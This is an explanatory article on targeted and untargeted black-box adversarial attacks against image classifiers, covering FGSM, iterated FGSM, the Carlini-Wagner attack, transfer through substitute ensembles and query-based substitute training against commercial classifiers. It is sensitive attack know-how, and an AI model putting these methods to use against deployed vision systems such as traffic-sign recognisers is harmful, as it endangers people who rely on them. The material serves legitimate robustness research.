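# Targeted and untargeted black-box attacks on image classifiers, and the use of substitute ensembles

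## The two attack goals and what black-box access means

An image classifier takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as a digit, a road sign or a breed of dog. An adversarial attack makes a small, deliberate change to the picture so that the classifier mislabels it, although a person would still name it correctly. Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported in 2013 that neural networks, which most modern classifiers use, are vulnerable to such changes, and many papers on attacks and defences have followed.

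Attackers have one of two goals. In an untargeted attack any wrong label will do. In a targeted attack the attacker picks one wrong label in advance, the target label, and every other outcome is a failure. Attackers also differ in access. A white-box attacker holds the classifier itself, with all its internal numbers. A black-box attacker does not, and often works instead on a substitute, a model that the attacker does hold in full, before sending the altered pictures to the classifier under attack, the victim. A picture that succeeds on the victim as well has transferred. (Many papers call the victim the "target model", which is easy to confuse with the target label, and call the substitute a "surrogate" or "source model".)

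Untargeted and targeted attacks differ greatly in how well they transfer. *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2016) reports tests of both on large photographic classifiers. Untargeted images transferred readily, but targeted images made with existing methods almost never received their target label from another model. A large share did so only when the group attacked an ensemble of substitutes. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) is a review that covers more than a hundred transfer attacks of both kinds.

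### From pixels to a label

To a classifier, an image $x$ is a long list of numbers, one for each pixel in a grey picture and three for each pixel in a colour one. The network turns the list into one raw score per label. These scores are the logits, $Z_1(x), Z_2(x), \dots$, and a final step, the softmax, converts them into positive numbers that add up to one:

$$p_i(x) = \frac{e^{Z_i(x)}}{\sum_j e^{Z_j(x)}}$$

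Practitioners read $p_i(x)$ as the probability that the image belongs to class $i$. The label, $f(x)$, is the class with the highest probability.

A hypothetical classifier has three labels: stop, no entry and speed limit 80. For a photograph of a stop sign, it computes logits of 4, 2 and 1. The softmax turns these into probabilities of about 84%, 11% and 4%, so the classifier correctly labels the photograph "stop".

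Training and attacks both need a measure of how far the output lies from a given label. The usual choice is the cross-entropy loss, $J(x, y) = -\log p_y(x)$, where $p_y(x)$ is the probability that the network assigns to label $y$. For the photograph above, the loss is 0.17 with respect to "stop" and 3.17 with respect to "speed limit 80". During training, an algorithm holds the images fixed and adjusts the network's weights to reduce the loss. An attacker instead holds the weights fixed and examines how the loss responds to the pixels. The gradient with respect to the image, $\nabla_x J(x, y)$, describes this response. It has one entry per pixel value, giving the rate at which the loss rises as that value rises. Backpropagation, the standard procedure for computing gradients in training, computes all the entries in one backward pass, but it needs the weights. An attacker without them has to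 estimate the gradient from the network's outputs on many queries or use the gradient of a substitute network.

### Any wrong label, or one in particular

Liu and colleagues state the two goals as conditions on the altered image $x'$. Let $y$ be the true label, and suppose that the classifier gets the original right, $f(x) = y$. Then

- an untargeted attack needs $f(x') \neq y$;
- a targeted attack needs $f(x') = t$, for a label $t \neq y$ fixed beforehand.

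Both must also satisfy $d(x, x') \leq B$, where $d$ is some measure of distance and $B$ is the perturbation budget.

Suppose an attacker alters the stop sign, aiming for "speed limit 80", and the logits become 2, 3 and 2.5. The probabilities are now roughly 19% for stop, 51% for no entry and 31% for speed limit 80, so the label is "no entry". The image meets the untargeted condition but not the targeted one, even though the probability of the target label has risen about sevenfold. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018), a report on a public contest, describes a real case in which a team applied random augmentations to the images while computing a targeted attack. The classifiers typically returned a wrong label other than the target, and the team's success rate fell sharply even on classifiers to which it had full access.

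Every successful targeted attack also succeeds as an untargeted one. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) describes an untargeted attack as an efficient but often less accurate way of running a targeted attack towards every wrong label and keeping the result closest to the original image.

The difficulty of a targeted attack depends on how the attacker picks $t$. Carlini and Wagner tried the easiest wrong label for each image, a random one and the hardest one. On handwritten digits, with full access to the network and the best of their loss functions, the average change needed (in the $L_2$ distance defined below) was 1.94, 3.47 and 6.03 respectively. A targeted result is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how the targets were chosen. Liu and colleagues chose theirs by hand so that each target's meaning was far from that of the true label.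 Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, used the label that the network rated least likely, because with a thousand classes an untargeted attack can produce an uninteresting mistake, such as confusing one breed of sled dog with another. Targeting the least likely label instead forces an error like mistaking a dog for an aeroplane.

### How large a change counts as small

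Three measures of distance recur. The $L_\infty$ distance is the largest change to any single pixel value, with no limit on how many values change. The $L_2$ distance is ordinary Euclidean distance, the square root of the summed squared changes, and it can stay small when many values each move a little. The root mean square deviation, RMSD, is the $L_2$ distance averaged over the $N$ values in the image:

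$$\text{RMSD}(x, x') = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{N}\textstyle\sum_i (x'_i - x_i)^2}$$

Some papers scale pixel values from 0 to 1 and others from 0 to 255. Wang and colleagues give an $L_\infty$ budget of 16/255 as common practice for photographs, so no value may change by more than 16 on the 255 scale. Kurakin and colleagues kept to that limit because people see such changes as slight noise, if they notice them at all. Liu and colleagues used a looser budget in their main comparisons, with an average RMSD of about 23 on the 255 scale. RMSD can never exceed the $L_\infty$ distance, so an image with an RMSD of 23 has at least one value that changed by 23 or more, which exceeds the 16/255 limit. The transfer rates Liu and colleagues report are therefore not directly comparable with those measured under the tighter budget.

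Images of digits tolerate much larger changes. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) allowed each pixel to change by a quarter of its full range, about 64 steps out of 255, because each pixel in those images encodes little more than ink or no ink and people can still read the result. Carlini and Wagner concede that none of these distances perfectly measures how similar images look to a person.

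### Three ways to compute the change

All three methods below are white-box methods. In a black-box attack the attacker runs them on a substitute and hopes for transfer.

**The fast gradient sign method (FGSM).** Goodfellow and colleagues proposed to take the gradient once and move every pixel value by the same amount $\varepsilon$, up or down according to the sign of its entry:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla_x J(x, y))$$

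To explain why so crude a step works, they start with a linear model, whose score is a weighted sum of $n$ inputs. If each input moves by $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign, the score shifts by $\varepsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average size of a weight. No pixel value changes by more than $\varepsilon$, but the shift in the score grows with $n$, and a colour photograph of 299 by 299 pixels has 268,203 values. They argued that deep networks behave linearly enough for the same thing to happen. With their budget of a quarter of the pixel range, the method raised the error rate on handwritten digits to 99.9% for a simple softmax classifier and 89.4% for a deeper network.

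The targeted form changes the label and the sign:

$$x' = x - \varepsilon \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla_x J(x, t))$$

Here the attacker lowers the loss for $t$ instead of raising the loss for $y$. The 2019 survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* describes this as a single step of gradient descent towards the point within the budget where the network is most likely to output $t$. On the stop sign, the untargeted step lowers the probability of "stop", and it doesn't matter which other labels become more likely as a result. The targeted step has to raise the probability of "speed limit 80" in particular.

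**Iterated FGSM.** One step relies on the gradient at the original image, which soon goes out of date as the image moves. Kurakin and colleagues therefore took many small steps of size $\alpha$, computed a fresh gradient at each, and clipped the result so that no value strayed more than $\varepsilon$ from where it began:

$$x_{k+1} = \text{Clip}_{x,\varepsilon}\{x_k + \alpha \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla_x J(x_k, y))\}$$

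The targeted version again replaces $y$ with $t$ and the plus with a minus. With pixel values from 0 to 255, $\alpha = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 16$, their rule for the number of steps gives 20. A companion paper, *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016), reports error rates of 63% to 69% under one-step FGSM on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The iterated method, aimed at the least likely label, caused a misclassification in over 99% of cases, counting any wrong label and not only the target.

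However, an attack's success on the model used to create it is a poor guide to its success on other models. Wang and colleagues made images for an untargeted attack using one network, ResNet-50, and tested them on another, VGG-16. Iterated FGSM fooled ResNet-50 on 99.6% of the images but VGG-16 on only 36.5%. The one-step method fooled ResNet-50 on 49.2% and VGG-16 on 54.6%.

**The Carlini-Wagner attack (C&W).** FGSM spends its whole budget at once. Carlini and Wagner instead search for the smallest change that does the job, by minimising

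$$\|x' - x\|_2^2 + c \cdot g(x')$$

where $g$ measures how far the attack still is from its goal and $c$ sets the balance between the two terms. In the targeted form,

$$g(x') = \max\left(\max_{i \neq t} Z_i(x') - Z_t(x'),\; -\kappa\right)$$

The inner difference is the lead that the best rival label still has over the target. *From Sound Representation to Model Robustness* (2020), a paper on sound classifiers, writes out the untargeted counterpart, which needs only some label to overtake the true one:

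$$g(x') = \max\left(Z_y(x') - \max_{i \neq y} Z_i(x'),\; -\kappa\right)$$

For the altered stop sign, with logits 2, 3 and 2.5, the untargeted difference is 2 − 3 = −1, so "stop" no longer has the highest logit. The targeted difference is 3 − 2.5 = 0.5, so the target label's logit is still 0.5 below the highest.

The confidence parameter $\kappa$ sets how far the target class's logit must exceed every other logit before the search can stop widening the gap. With $\kappa = 0$, the target only needs the highest logit, while $\kappa = 10$ requires a lead of 10, which makes the target about 22,000 times as probable as the runner-up. Carlini and Wagner used zero for ordinary white-box attacks and proposed high-confidence images for testing transfer, because an image that barely fools one model may not fool another. *Boosting Targeted Black-Box Attacks via Ensemble Substitute Training and Linear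 Augmentation* (2019), a study of attacks through trained substitutes, used 10 because that value worked best.

The method is slow. When Carlini and Wagner compared versions of $g$, they ran 20 rounds of binary search for the best $c$, each with 10,000 gradient steps, whereas FGSM needs a single gradient. The results depended heavily on $g$. With random target labels on handwritten digits, the logit version succeeded on every image. The version that took the same difference between probabilities succeeded on 44% to 74%, depending on how the search kept pixel values within range. Cross-entropy loss, which also uses probabilities, succeeded on every image but needed larger changes than the logit version.

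### What the attacker can get out of the victim

*Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) defines black-box access as being able to observe only the model's outputs. Wang and colleagues divide it further by what the victim model returns when the attacker sends it an image. Each such exchange, of one image and the model's answer, is a query.

When the victim model returns its full vector of probabilities, an attacker can use them to guide the search. Wang and colleagues call such attacks score-based. With the altered stop sign, the attacker would see that the probability of "speed limit 80" had risen from 4% to 31%, suggesting that the change was in the right direction.

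In the label-only setting, the victim model returns just the winning label, and attacks that work from it are called decision-based. The same query now returns only "no entry", so the attacker can't see the progress towards the target.

*No queries at all.* In pure transfer the attacker prepares the image entirely on substitutes and sends it once, as the attack itself.

Training a substitute on the victim's outputs falls between these, since the attacker queries the victim to build the substitute and then relies on transfer. *Boosting Targeted Black-Box Attacks* assumes that the victim returns probabilities, and limits the attacker to a tenth as many queries as there are images in the victim's training set.

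The attacker's knowledge of the training data also varies, and papers do not always state it prominently. Liu and colleagues observe that in earlier substitute attacks the attacker controlled the training and test sets, and only the model and the training process were hidden. They attacked Clarifai.com, a commercial image-labelling service, without knowing its model or training data and without querying it to build a substitute. Its list of labels also differed from the one their own networks used. However, most of their measurements are between networks trained on the same public collection of photographs, which is an easier test.

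### The three datasets

| Dataset | Contents | Classes | Usual input | Images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Handwritten digits, greyscale | 10 | 28 × 28 | 60,000 training, 10,000 test |
| GTSRB | German traffic signs, colour | 43 | 48 × 48 after rescaling | 39,209 training, 12,630 test |
| ImageNet | Photographs of objects and animals, colour | 1,000 | 299 × 299 for the Inception v3 network | 50,000 validation |

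The number of classes barely affects the task of an untargeted attack, but it changes how to interpret a targeted result. If the victim model's wrong labels were random, they would match a given target one time in 9 on MNIST, one in 42 on GTSRB and one in 999 on ImageNet.

### Counting successes

The misclassification rate is the share of altered images that the victim labels incorrectly. Wang and colleagues call this the attack success rate. For untargeted attacks, Liu and colleagues instead report the victim's accuracy on the altered images, so a lower number means a stronger attack. For example, 19% accuracy means 81% misclassification.

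For targeted attacks Liu and colleagues use the matching rate, the share of all attempts that the victim classifies as the target label.

The conditional success rate has a smaller denominator, because it counts only attempts that already succeeded on the substitute. *Explore the vulnerability of black-box models via diffusion models* (2025) writes the untargeted version as a conditional probability:

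$$P\left(f_{\text{victim}}(x') \neq y \;\middle|\; f_{\text{substitute}}(x') \neq y\right)$$

*Transferable Perturbations of Deep Feature Distributions* (2020) reports this rate and its targeted version, in which both models must classify the image as $t$. Suppose an attacker makes 100 targeted images. The substitute classifies 80 of them as $t$, and the victim classifies 20 of those 80 as $t$ and none of the rest. The matching rate is 20% and the conditional success rate is 25%.

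In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin and colleagues match each way of counting to a kind of attacker. The conditional rate suits an attacker who tests each altered image on a substitute and sends only those that fool it, while the rate over all attempts suits one who alters every available image and sends them all. They tested images altered iteratively towards the least likely label and transferred between two models with the same architecture. The success rate was 13% by the conditional count and 32% over all attempts. Both figures count any wrong label as a success, and the 32% includes photographs that the victim would have misclassified without an attack.

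## Why a chosen label is harder to reach than any wrong label

Even with full access to a network, Carlini and Wagner needed changes to the image about three times as large for the hardest wrong label as for the easiest. The reason is easiest to see in a linear classifier, where an exact formula gives the distance to each label's boundary. With deep networks, a black-box attacker faces a second difficulty, because the attack must produce the chosen label on a network whose gradients the attacker can't compute.

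### Distances in a linear classifier

A linear classifier computes each logit as a weighted sum of the pixel values plus a constant, $Z_i(x) = w_i \cdot x + b_i$. The boundary between the true class $y$ and another class $j$ is the set of images on which the two logits are equal. For a linear classifier this boundary is flat, and Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, give the $L_2$ distance from an image to it:

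$$d_j(x) = \frac{Z_y(x) - Z_j(x)}{\|w_y - w_j\|_2}$$

The numerator is the true class's lead over $j$. The denominator is the rate at which this lead shrinks when the image moves straight towards the boundary. For an $L_\infty$ budget, the formula is the same except that the denominator is the sum of the absolute values of the entries of $w_y - w_j$ instead of its length.

An untargeted attack succeeds as soon as any class overtakes $y$, so the smallest change it needs is the smallest of the $d_j$. A targeted attack needs a change of at least $d_t$, which is at least as large, and it may need more because $t$ must also beat every other class. On ImageNet, an untargeted attack needs one of 999 inequalities to hold (some $Z_j$ above $Z_y$), while a targeted attack needs 999 inequalities to hold at once ($Z_t$ above every other logit).

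Suppose a linear classifier gives an image logits of 5 for its true class A, 4 for B and 1 for C, and the weight vectors of any two classes are a distance of 2 apart. The image is then (5 − 4)/2 = 0.5 from the boundary between A and B, and (5 − 1)/2 = 2 from the boundary between A and C. An untargeted attack therefore needs a change of just over 0.5, while an attack that targets C needs at least four times as much.

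Reaching C takes a change slightly longer than 2. Because the weight vectors are equally far apart, a step towards C also raises B's logit relative to A's. After a step of length 2, the logits of A and C are equal, but B's, which began 1 below A's, is now 1 above both, so the classifier outputs B. The shortest change that makes C's logit equal to the higher of the other two has length $\sqrt{13/3}$, or about 2.08. The extra length depends on the directions of the weight vectors. If the step towards C left the gap between A and B unchanged, 2 would be enough.

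With only two classes, the one wrong label is also the only possible target, so targeted and untargeted attacks are the same problem. Each class added to a linear classifier can make an untargeted attack easier by bringing the nearest boundary closer, and can make a targeted attack harder by adding another score that the target's score must exceed.

The boundaries of deep networks are curved, so Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues replace the network with its linear approximation at the current image, step to the nearest boundary of that approximation, and repeat. On GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier, the changes they found averaged 0.19% of the image's $L_2$ length. Their search is greedy and doesn't guarantee the smallest change, so the nearest boundary may be even closer.

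### The same label on another network

An attacker who has the network itself can reach a distant label mostly by using more computation and changing the image somewhat more. Liu and colleagues reached the target label on every image they tried, but ran into difficulty when they tested the same images on other networks.

The experiment used five ImageNet networks, namely VGG-16, GoogLeNet, ResNet-50, ResNet-101 and ResNet-152. The researchers chose 100 validation photographs that all five classified correctly and picked a target label for each by hand. Each network took a turn as the substitute, with the other four as victims. To alter an image, the researchers ran 100 steps of Adam, a common variant of gradient descent. They controlled the size of the change through the step size rather than a penalty on distance.

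| Substitute | Untargeted: accuracy left on the four victims | Targeted: matching rate on the substitute | Targeted: matching rate on the four victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 11–19% | 100% | 1–2% |
| ResNet-101 | 12–21% | 100% | 1–3% |
| ResNet-50 | 18–23% | 100% | 1–4% |
| VGG-16 | 5–22% | 100% | 1–2% |
| GoogLeNet | 19–39% | 100% | 0–1% |

On average across the twenty pairs of substitute and victim, the victim misclassified about 80% of the untargeted images but gave fewer than 2% of the targeted images their target label. Each percentage point represents one photograph, so the differences among the targeted rates mean little. The targeted rate is still above chance, so those attacks transferred slightly.

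Larger changes to the image helped untargeted attacks transfer to other networks but did not help targeted ones. With a much smaller step size, the untargeted images had an RMSD below 2 and fooled the network they were made on every time, but the other networks classified 84% to 100% of them correctly. Raising the RMSD to about 23 produced the transfer shown in the table. For targeted images, raising the RMSD from 23 to 31 left the matching rate on other networks between 0% and 5%. Even when the target only had to be among the victim's five most likely labels, the best pair reached 11% at an RMSD of 23.

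Liu and colleagues also sent the 100 targeted images made on VGG-16 to Clarifai.com. The service returned labels unrelated to the true content for 57% of them, so these succeeded as untargeted attacks. Only 2% succeeded as targeted attacks, with labels that the group judged by eye to be close to the target.

### What the geometry explains

Liu and colleagues looked for the cause by comparing how the five networks respond around the same image, starting with their gradients. The cosine of the angle between two networks' gradients averaged 0.01 to 0.04, where 1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle. Two random directions in a space of 150,000 pixel values typically have a cosine of about 0.003, so the gradients are slightly more aligned than chance would produce. A small step along the substitute's gradient therefore changes the victim's loss by only 1% to 4% as much as an equal step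 along the victim's own gradient.

Nearly perpendicular gradients are consistent with the failure of the smallest changes to transfer. They also count against an earlier explanation from Goodfellow and colleagues, who attributed transfer to perturbations that line up closely with a model's weights. However, they can't explain the gap between targeted and untargeted attacks, because they should hamper untargeted attacks too, and about 80% of the untargeted images still transferred.

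The group also mapped how five networks labeled altered versions of one photograph, of an anemone fish. They added varying amounts of two patterns to it, VGG-16's gradient and a random pattern at right angles to that gradient, and recorded each network's label across the resulting plane of images. On all five networks, the correct label filled only a patch around the original photograph, and the edges of the five patches lined up well. The patches were also narrower along the gradient than along the random pattern. An image pushed far enough along VGG-16's gradient therefore leaves the correct region on all five networks at roughly the same point, which is enough for an untargeted attack to succeed.

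VGG-16's patch also had a small hole near the original image that the other networks' patches lacked. An image in that hole fools only VGG-16, which may be another reason very small changes rarely transfer.

The networks agreed less outside the region where they labelled the image correctly. Along the gradient, the first wrong label was "orange" for all three ResNets, but further out even the ResNets gave different labels. A target label chosen because its meaning is far from the true label's probably lies in this outer region. If so, its position in the substitute is a poor guide to its position in the victim. This could plausibly explain the low matching rates, but the evidence is one slice around one photograph, for networks that were current in 2016.

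The slice also contained few of the 1,000 labels. ResNet-50 assigned 9, VGG-16 and ResNet-152 assigned 10 each, and ResNet-101 and GoogLeNet assigned 21 each. Liu and colleagues argue that one-step targeted attacks fail because they search along a single line and so reach only a handful of labels. Those attacks hit their target on about 1% of images even on the network that supplied the gradient, however large the step. The scarcity of labels doesn't explain the results in the table, because those images were made in 100 steps with a fresh gradient each time, and the network used to make them always assigned the target label.

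A second slice for the same photograph suggests that the victim does have a region for the target label near the original image. The group drew this slice towards a targeted image that they had made on four networks together, without ResNet-101. ResNet-101 also had a region for the target label in this slice, with nearly the same centre as on the other four networks but a much smaller area. The target label was therefore reachable on the unseen network but hard to find.

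### Where the images land instead

Wrong labels transfer much better when the attacker hasn't chosen them. Liu and colleagues made untargeted images using VGG-16 as the substitute, and their percentages imply that a victim network repeated VGG-16's wrong label on 15 to 19 of every 100 images. When they chose the label themselves and used the same substitute, the victim gave that label on only 1 or 2 of every 100. So networks do agree on some wrong labels, but mainly on those an image reaches when the attack isn't aiming for a particular label.

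Not all of this agreement comes from the photographs. "Jigsaw puzzle" was one of the two most common wrong labels on every network, given to 7% to 15% of the images, which suggests that the networks sometimes responded to the look of the perturbation.

Ozbulak, Van Messem and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet*, studied a far larger set of 289,244 altered images that had transferred between seven networks. They compared each image's wrong label with the victim's ranking of labels for the unaltered photograph. In 71.1% of cases, the wrong label was one of the four that the victim had ranked just below the correct one. Among images of dogs and other canines, 84.6% were misclassified as another canine. This is partly because ImageNet has 130 canine classes, but 71.4% of bird images were misclassified as another bird, even though ImageNet has only 59 bird classes.

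The attacks pushed every image towards a selected label, but the group counted any wrong label as a success. Many of the images ended up with a close competitor of the true label, as the linear example predicts. The method exaggerates this pattern because the group tested the images after every iteration and stopped attacking each one once it was misclassified, which favours labels reached early in the attack. The pattern also may not hold at smaller budgets, because the projected gradient attack, one of the two they used, had an $L_\infty$ budget of 38/255, more than twice the usual one.

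### Damage that needs no direction

An attacker may be able to cause some mistakes without knowing anything about the victim. When Liu and colleagues added Gaussian noise with an RMSD of about 23.6, the five networks misclassified between 14% and 33% of the images, but none ever returned the target label. Part of any untargeted attack's score at this level of distortion therefore comes from damage to the image that does not help a targeted attack.

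Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, raise this objection to the field's usual test, an untargeted attack with a budget of 16/255. They argue that a high score on this test can reflect general distortion rather than a weakness the networks share. They recommend smaller budgets, or targeted attacks, as stricter tests.

Their experiments also show that the gap between untargeted and targeted attacks persists on newer networks. They made adversarial images on a standard ResNet-50 and sent them to ConvNeXt-B, a modern convolutional network, and to ViT-B and Swin-B, two transformers (networks that process an image as a sequence of patches). All four networks had classified the 500 original images correctly. One attack was projected gradient descent (PGD), which is iterated FGSM from a random starting point. At 16/255, its untargeted images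 fooled the other three networks 6.2% of the time on average. Its targeted images received the chosen label 99.4% of the time on ResNet-50 and never on the other three.

The strongest attack in the comparison, OPS, transforms the input while it computes the perturbation. Its success rate averaged 71.9% for untargeted attacks and 11.7% for targeted ones, with targeted rates of 20.2% on ConvNeXt-B, 10.6% on ViT-B and 4.4% on Swin-B. At a perturbation budget of 4/255, the averages fell to 14.3% untargeted and 0.3% targeted. Several of the other attacks missed the target on most images even on ResNet-50, so their failures on other models are weak evidence about transfer.

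Distortion probably inflates untargeted scores, but the size of the change can't fully explain them. Under the same 16/255 limit, PGD fooled the newer networks less than a tenth as often as OPS. The pattern of the change also matters, for both targeted and untargeted attacks. The drop at 4/255 doesn't prove that the earlier successes came only from distortion, because a smaller limit weakens every attack.

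### Features that networks share

The slices show that networks label distant images differently, but not why. One explanation involves features, the patterns that a network's neurons detect. A classifier's last layer computes its logits from the features in the layer before it. An attacker can remove the true label just by disturbing the features that support it, but producing a chosen label requires building up that label's features in a form that the victim network also detects.

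Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way*, tested how far such features carry over to another network. They altered 990 photographs, making one version for each of ten other photographs, so that a ResNet-50 computed nearly the same features for both. They then gave the 9,900 altered images to a second network and measured the cosine similarity between its features for each altered image and for the photograph it imitated.

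From a standard ResNet-50, the average cosine was 0.33 on VGG-16 and 0.07 on a vision transformer, ViT. The group then swapped in a "slightly robust" ResNet-50, which its developers had trained to withstand small adversarial changes (an $L_2$ length of up to 0.1). The cosines rose to 0.53 and 0.20, and success with target labels rose too:

| Substitute (ResNet-50) | Feature cosine on VGG-16 | Target hit on VGG-16 | Feature cosine on ViT | Target hit on ViT |
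|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.33 | 40.0% | 0.07 | 3.9% |
| Slightly robust | 0.53 | 78.8% | 0.20 | 33.4% |

Much stronger robustness undid the gain. When the substitute could withstand changes of length 5, the cosines fell back to 0.33 and 0.09. Target labels also transferred less well once robustness passed its best level. Springer and colleagues suggest that a very robust network does not use many of the fragile features that ordinary networks depend on, so an attack made on it does not change those features.

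The 40% success rate on VGG-16 is far above the 1% that Liu and colleagues measured for the same pair of architectures. The later experiment used random targets, 300 iterations and a loss designed for targeted transfer. With the ordinary cross-entropy loss, the standard substitute reached only 9.6%. The low rate in 2016 was therefore partly due to the attack method, and no fixed property of the networks limits the rate to a few per cent.

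The feature account fits the results well when only the substitute changes, but less well when comparing victims. With the standard ResNet-50 as substitute, the cosine was 0.53 for the features of CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions, yet only 0.4% of the targeted images received their target label from CLIP. On EfficientNet-B4, the cosine was 0.09 and the success rate was 39.6%. Networks may differ in how similar their features are for any two photographs, which would make the raw cosines incomparable across victims.

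Other evidence is consistent with the main result. In the top-five counts from Liu and colleagues, target labels transferred between two ResNets on 5% to 11% of images and between all other pairs of networks on 1% to 5%. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) reports strong transfer between close relatives such as DenseNet-121 and DenseNet-201, and attributes it to their very similar feature extractors. Otherwise, ordinary networks tend to focus on small local details that are particular to each network, and perturbations made on them focus on the same details. That paper covers transfer in general, not targeted attacks specifically. The review by Wang and colleagues finds that targeted attacks transfer better when they manipulate a network's intermediate features than when they manipulate its final logits.

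A shared architecture doesn't guarantee shared features. Wang, Zheng and colleagues ran untargeted PGD at 4/255 between a standard ResNet-50 and a robust one. Only 0.4% of the images transferred from the standard network to the robust one, and 5.6% transferred in the other direction. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that robust features are more universal than fragile ones, and supports this with a sharp rise in targeted transfer from a slightly robust substitute. The results for very robust networks limit how far this hypothesis holds.

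If the feature account is right, a targeted image that transfers should contain some features of its target class. *Concept-based Adversarial Attack* (2025) observes that methods built for transfer often do produce clear visual features of that class. It describes an attack as drawing images from the region where two probability distributions overlap. One distribution favours images that the attacked classifier assigns to the target class, and the other favours images close to the original. An image from this overlap transfers when a second classifier also gives the target class a high probability there. Allowing images to differ more from the original can move the overlap towards the region that the second classifier assigns to the target. The extra distortion that Liu and colleagues allowed brought no such benefit, so it evidently helps only when something steers the search towards that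 region.

*Improving Adversarial Transferability via Model Alignment* (2023) discusses a related cause: some perturbations sit on sharp peaks of the substitute's loss that other networks don't have. Images that match their target on 100% of attempts on the substitute but almost never on other networks would be consistent with this. But such peaks should hurt untargeted transfer too, and this doesn't explain why they hurt targeted transfer so much more.

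Mathematical theory doesn't yet explain why a chosen label is harder to reach. *Understanding Model Ensemble in Transferable Adversarial Attack* (2024) calls the theory of transfer limited. It lists bounds that link transfer to smooth models and similar gradients, evidence that flat regions of the loss play a role, and a result suggesting that flatness isn't enough. *Adversarial Attacks of Vision Tasks in the Past 10 Years* (2024), a survey, adds an estimate that the adversarial directions around an MNIST image span a space of about 25 dimensions, which overlaps considerably between models. These results don't separate targeted from untargeted transfer, and they don't predict how much transfer drops when an attacker insists on one label.

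## Training one substitute from the victim's answers

In Liu and colleagues' experiments, the substitute and the victim were separate networks trained on the same public photographs. An attacker who can query the victim can instead train the substitute to copy it. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) did this in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, with as few as 100 images of their own and only the victim's label for each query. Their attack was untargeted.

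### The training loop

In principle, an attacker could query every possible image and end up with a perfect copy. For greyscale pictures of 28 by 28 pixels with 256 brightness levels, that would take $256^{784}$ queries. Papernot and colleagues also tried querying random noise, but substitutes could not learn from the answers, probably because noise is so unlike the images the victim was built to classify. They therefore start from a few realistic images and work outwards:

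1. Collect a small set of seed images, $S_0$, of the kind the victim classifies.
2. Choose an architecture for the substitute. For images, a convolutional network is the natural choice.
3. Send each new image to the victim and record the label.
4. Train the substitute from scratch on all the labelled images.
5. Make one new image from each image in the set, add the new images to the set, and return to step 3.

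Step 5 is called Jacobian-based augmentation. The Jacobian $J_F(x)$ of the substitute $F$ is a table of derivatives, with one row per label and one column per pixel value. Each entry is the rate at which the substitute's probability for that label rises as the pixel value rises. If $v(x)$ is the label that the victim gave to $x$, the set grows by the rule

$$S_{\rho+1} = S_\rho \cup \{x + \lambda \cdot \text{sign}(J_F(x)[v(x)]) : x \in S_\rho\}$$

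where $\rho$ counts the rounds and $\lambda$ is the step size. The victim's label picks out one row of the table, and the sign reduces each entry of that row to a direction, up or down. Suppose the victim labels a digit "7" and three of its pixels have values of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9. If the substitute's derivatives for "7" at those pixels are 0.03, −0.4 and 0.001, the signs are plus, minus and plus. With $\lambda = 0.1$ the new values are 0.3, 0.4 and 1.0. The new image therefore lies in a direction along which the substitute's output changes quickly, and the victim's answer there either confirms the substitute's prediction or corrects it.

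Later papers write the step with the opposite sign. *PRADA* (Juuti, Szyller and colleagues, 2018) uses the gradient of the substitute's loss for the victim's label, which makes the step identical to untargeted FGSM. The loss falls as the label's probability rises, which reverses the sign. The formula printed by Papernot and colleagues moves an image deeper into its current class, while the later version moves it towards the boundary. The difference matters less when the attacker alternates between the two directions. Papernot and colleagues found that flipping the sign of $\lambda$ every few rounds gave a better copy of the victim. Their explanation is that repeated steps in one direction push pixel values out of the permitted range, where clipping cuts them off.

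### How many queries it takes

Each round doubles the set, so $n$ seed images grow to $n \cdot 2^\rho$ after $\rho$ rounds, and the attacker queries the victim once per image. Starting from 100 seeds, six rounds take $100 \times 2^6 = 6{,}400$ queries and ten rounds take 102,400.

Papernot and colleagues slow this growth with reservoir sampling, a way to draw a fixed number of items at random from a list of unknown length. The first $\sigma$ rounds run as usual. In every later round, the attacker draws only $\kappa$ images from the set and augments those, so the total becomes

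$$n \cdot 2^\sigma + \kappa(\rho - \sigma)$$

With 100 seeds, $\sigma = 3$, $\kappa = 400$ and ten rounds, the attacker sends $800 + 2{,}800 = 3{,}600$ queries instead of 102,400. After nine rounds against a neural network trained on MNIST, a substitute trained with the alternating step gave the same label as the victim on 89.28% of test images. Adding reservoir sampling lowered this to 82.90%. The basic method, with neither refinement, reached 78.01%.

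The group tested the saving on classifiers that Amazon and Google had trained automatically from MNIST images. They trained both neural-network and logistic-regression substitutes, made untargeted FGSM images with $\varepsilon = 0.3$, and counted the share that each victim misclassified:

| Queries | Amazon, neural network | Amazon, logistic regression | Google, neural network | Google, logistic regression |
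|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 87.44% | 96.19% | 84.50% | 88.94% |
| 6,400 | 96.78% | 96.43% | 97.17% | 92.05% |
| 2,000, with both refinements | 95.68% | 95.83% | 91.57% | 97.72% |

Cutting the queries by more than two thirds lowered the attack's success rate on Amazon by about one percentage point or less. On Google, the rate fell by almost six points with one substitute and rose by almost six with the other, so the effect of the refinements depends on the pairing of substitute and victim. Amazon's classifier was a logistic regression, a model with no hidden layers, which helps to explain why a logistic regression substitute did so well after 800 queries.

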